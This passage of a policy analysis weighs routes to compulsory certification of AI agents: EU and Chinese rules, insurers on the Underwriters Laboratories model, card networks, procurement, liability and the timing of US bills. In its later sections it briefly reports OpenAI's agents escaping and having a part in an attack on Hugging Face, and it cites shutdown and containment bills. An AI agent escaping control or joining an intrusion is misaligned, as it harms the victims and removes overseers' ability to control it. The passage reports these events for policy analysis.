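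The AI Act also exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless a public authority uses them or their design later changes significantly. An agent whose developer replaces the model every few months would soon lose this exemption. That is generally good for safety, but it gives some companies a reason to keep an old model in service.

### Britain and China

Britain has no general law requiring approval of AI agents, and its regulators act within their own fields. The Financial Conduct Authority, for instance, can restrict what a bank does, including its use of AI agents. The broadest compulsory approval of AI that acts on its own will probably come from the Automated Vehicles Act, which covers only vehicles and which the government has planned to bring fully into effect in the second half of 2027.

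China's mandatory pre-release checks predate the recent US testing. *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington* compares that testing with China's 2023 measures on generative AI, which require a provider to complete a security assessment and register its algorithm before it offers the public a service that could influence public opinion.

A Chinese technical document from 2024 sets an unusually concrete pass mark. The provider samples at least 1,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The test mainly covers forbidden content. This example shows that a government can impose a pass mark quickly when it knows what it wants to measure, but under the same pass mark a payments agent could make 100 mistakes in 1,000 tasks and still pass.

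### Insurers and the example of Underwriters Laboratories

Insurers helped turn a private certificate into a requirement in the early days of electricity. In 1893 they feared fires at the Chicago World's Fair, where thousands of electric lamps hung in temporary buildings, and sent the electrician William Henry Merrill to inspect the fair. The next year he opened a small laboratory with money from insurance associations. It became Underwriters Laboratories (UL), which tested products such as wires and fire doors, wrote standards for them and put its label on those that passed. Manufacturers' fees later replaced the insurers' money.

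The UL label acquired legal force over most of a century. Many American cities and states adopted electrical codes under which inspectors look for equipment listed by a recognised laboratory. Federal workplace rules now require such a laboratory to approve many kinds of equipment, and UL competes with other laboratories for this work. The change was gradual because UL first had to show that its tests identified products that caused fires, which insurers could check against their own claims records.

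AI insurers have far fewer claims to learn from, but a simple example shows when a certificate would save them more than it costs. Suppose a business runs an agent that has a 1% chance each year of causing a $1 million loss. The insurer expects to pay $10,000 a year. If certified agents cause such losses half as often, the certificate saves the insurer $5,000 per customer per year. Examining one agent for a year might cost about $464,000, as estimated earlier, so the certificate would pay for itself once 93 insured businesses used the same agent. It would not pay for itself for an agent that one company had built for its own use.

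The shared model makes the insurer's position worse. If 1,000 insured businesses use the agent and their failures are unrelated, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year, or $10 million. If the failures all come from one bad update that happens once in a century, the yearly average is the same, but the insurer has to pay $1 billion at once. That would bankrupt a small insurer, so it would want control over updates as well as a certificate, or it might refuse to provide cover.

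Insurers can more easily refuse cover, and some have. Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to use optional standard wording from the data company Verisk to exclude harm from generative AI from general liability policies. An exclusion encourages certification only if another insurer sells the missing cover and asks for a certificate, as AIUC does. A major accident could therefore lead insurers either to exclude AI harm or to ask for certificates, depending on whether they believe by then that certified agents are measurably safer.

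### Large buyers and professional rules

A large buyer can make a certificate compulsory for its suppliers without any law. Since 2004, the main payment card companies have required shops that accept cards to meet a common security standard, PCI DSS. Small shops mostly fill in a questionnaire, while the largest need a formal assessment. Banks and card companies could impose similar conditions on agents that make payments, because a payments agent is useless if they refuse its transactions.

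Government purchasing is a slower route. The Pentagon announced a cybersecurity certificate for its contractors in 2019, but the rule allowing it to require the certificate in contracts took effect only in November 2025 and is being phased in over three years. At that pace, a purchasing rule for agents proposed in January 2027 would start to apply in 2033.

OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for federal regulation includes what the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) calls a procurement gate. The institute objects that this gate, like the blueprint's audits and risk evaluations, relies on methods that don't yet exist. A government that introduced the gate too early would have to accept weak evidence or buy nothing. But purchasing rules could start with requirements that examiners can already check, such as spending limits that an agent can't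 change or logs that it can't delete.

Professional rules have so far made people responsible for the tools they use. In 2024 the American Bar Association told lawyers that they must understand the limits of the AI they use and check its work as closely as the task requires, but it did not tell them to use certified products. Hospitals may come under stronger pressure. A hospital accredited by the Joint Commission, a private body, can usually take part in Medicare without a separate routine state inspection. If the Joint Commission required accredited hospitals to use certified agents, few could easily refuse.

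### The dispute over compulsion

In November 2026, Amodei proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside AI companies and government power to block risky training. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he also suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). On this view, leading companies want rules that their smaller rivals cannot afford.

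The sponsors of FRONTIER tie the law to very large spending on AI so that smaller model developers can avoid "unnecessary federal red tape", according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. A spending threshold works for laws about frontier models but not for a certificate that every agent needs. A fee of $464,000 is about 0.01% of annual revenue for a company that earns $5 billion, but 46% for one that earns $1 million. A fair regime would have to make the examination much cheaper for agents that can do little damage, and let small companies reuse the results of tests on the underlying model.

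Anthropic's own lobbying gives Sacks's charge some support. In October, Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that the company had shown to members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) recounts that the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. Developers could pay their evaluators, provided the payment did not depend on the result, and the bill would override some state laws. Anthropic replied that the draft contained policies it had advocated openly since June. None of the agent incidents of 2026 came close to that much damage, so the government could rarely have used this blocking power. On the other hand, Amodei's November plan would slow Anthropic as well as its rivals,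 which weakens the charge of regulatory capture.

Campaigners fear a different kind of capture, in which companies write their own rules. On 16 September a coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation, Consumer Reports and Public Citizen asked Senate leaders for binding standards set by the government and for mandatory, independent audits (ARI, 2026). Their letter also asked Congress not to replace strong state laws with weaker federal ones. Supporters of a single national law reply that fifty different sets of rules would be expensive to follow. This is a serious problem for a product certificate, since an agent sold across the country might need fifty. States could reduce the cost by accepting one another's certificates, as they already do with driving licences.

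Requiring a certificate before publication could end much of the volunteer work on open models, because a volunteer who improves a published model has no revenue from which to pay an examiner and may never learn who uses it. The business that turns the model into an agent could seek the certificate instead, since it chooses the tools and earns money from the agent. That business might know less than the developer about how the model was trained, but it would have the weights, unlike a customer of a closed model.

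Some opponents of approval systems would rather rely on liability, which would let victims sue for compensation. A developer that must pay for every accident has a reason to improve safety beyond what any checklist requires, and small companies would face no examination fee. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell explains when liability is likely to fail. Two of his conditions fit agents well: the company may be unable to pay for the harm, and the victim may never sue. A developer with $10 million can pay at most 1% of a $1 billion loss. In 2026, most victims of agents learned what had happened only because the developer told them.

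SAFE AI combines liability with testing, which avoids some of the weaknesses of each. A law could also require developers to insure against claims. Insurers would then have a reason to demand certificates, so liability would indirectly lead to compulsory certification. This would work only if insurers agreed to cover the risk.

### What could be in force by the end of 2028

Legislators respond to AI incidents quickly, at least with proposals. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a model shut down in certain emergencies. The bill appeared on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack. Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026) reports that by late August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to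 add model containment rules to the FRONTIER Act. FRONTIER had gone from discussion draft to bill in seven weeks, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*.

Passing a law is much slower. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September, but none had reached a vote of the full House (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Senators were discussing a duty of care for AI developers, under which the Commerce Secretary could ask for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors must reintroduce it.

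The fastest of the six certification laws described earlier took eight months from the accident to passage. The next table applies that pace to the Hugging Face attack and to two imagined accidents, then adds three possible delays before a provision takes effect: almost none, as for SAFE AI's emergency powers; 180 days, the deadline the July version of FRONTIER set for its main rules; and 18 months, as for most of SAFE AI.

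| Delay after passage | Hugging Face attack, July 2026 | Accident in January 2027 | Accident in January 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | March 2027 | September 2027 | September 2028 |
| 180 days | September 2027 | March 2028 | March 2029 |
| 18 months | September 2028 | March 2029 | March 2030 |

Congress would have to pass a duty with an 18-month delay by the end of June 2027 for it to apply by the end of 2028. An accident in January 2027 would leave five months, less than any of the six laws took. The full SAFE AI regime could therefore be in force in 2028 only if Congress acts on the incidents of 2026 or moves faster than it did after any of the earlier accidents. After an accident in January 2028, a statute could add little more than new emergency powers by the end of that year.

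At the median pace of about two years, a law prompted by the Hugging Face attack would pass in the summer of 2028, and one prompted by an accident in January 2027 would pass in early 2029. Even these dates are optimistic for compulsory certification, because agencies miss deadlines and examiners still need licences and staff once the rules exist. Hashim and colleagues call 18 months a very long wait given the pace of AI, but a shorter delay could leave developers with a legal duty and nobody qualified to examine them.

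Politics could speed up compulsory certification or stop it. Hashim and colleagues expect Democrats to control Congress from January 2027, and MONITOR's sponsor is a Democrat. Trump can veto bills until January 2029, and Congress needs two-thirds of both chambers to override him. In June, the White House was sceptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). But the same administration has already made Anthropic withdraw two models, so an accident that killed many Americans could change its position.

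Commercial pressure could work faster. Business insurance usually renews once a year. If an accident happened in January 2028 and an insurer took six months to decide to require certificates, it could add the condition to every policy that renewed from July. With renewals spread evenly over the year, about half its customers would face the condition by the end of December. They could meet it only if certifiers had enough capacity.

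### Which incident would lead to which regime

The table below matches the six kinds of incident described earlier to the regime each would most likely produce. Every entry is an inference from existing powers, the bills under discussion and the historical cases, and assumes one serious incident in 2027.

| Kind of incident | Most likely regime | Could it apply by the end of 2028? |
|---|---|---|
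| Intrusion | Tests of frontier models, with emergency orders | Emergency orders, yes; full testing only if Congress is very quick |
| Destroyed data or services | Certificates demanded by insurers and large customers | Yes, for some businesses |
| Financial loss | Bank supervisors' conditions on agents that move money | Yes |
| Bodily harm | Approval of medical agents under device law | Yes, for some uses |
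| Infrastructure failure | Mandatory standards for operators that use agents | Possibly, in the electricity sector |
| One fault, many customers | Emergency suspension first, then separate rules in each sector | Suspension, yes; one certificate for all agents, unlikely |

An incident that causes bodily harm offers the shortest legal route to real certification. If an agent that copies medication lists between hospital systems injured patients in several American hospitals, its maker might argue that it is record-keeping software, much of which Congress excluded from medical device law in 2016. But the 2016 law also lets the FDA regulate a type of record-keeping software again if it finds that serious harm is reasonably likely. The FDA must first publish a proposed order and allow at least 30 days for comments. It could then require approval of such agents within months, without new legislation,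 although hospitals might have to keep using unapproved agents until the first reviews were complete.

A regulator would also have suitable powers to respond if an agent caused an electricity failure. In the United States, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission can order the industry's standards body to write a reliability standard, which becomes compulsory once the commission approves it. Congress created this system in 2005, two years after a blackout that affected about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. A new standard might require operators to test an agent before it controls substations and to remain able to run them without it. The electricity company would bear this duty, and might then ask the agent's developer for a certificate.

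Bank supervisors can act even faster, since they can require an individual bank to restrict its agents after an ordinary examination. But the conditions might stay confidential and differ from bank to bank. A developer would then face several versions of the same demand before anyone created a common certificate.

The bills in Congress are best suited to an intrusion, because most of their sponsors had the incidents of 2026 in mind. Representative Erin Houchin, a co-sponsor of FRONTIER, cited the escape of OpenAI's agents when she announced her support, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Another serious break-in would probably strengthen the case for testing the most capable models before release. It would do less to strengthen the case for testing agents built on smaller models, even though businesses may run far more of them.

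A single faulty update that harmed hospitals, banks and shops on the same day would be the strongest argument for requiring one certificate for all agents. But because no single regulator would be responsible, a law requiring it would probably not be in place by 2028. If the model's developer withdrew the update within hours, as CrowdStrike did in 2024, the emergency might be over before legislators had drafted a bill.
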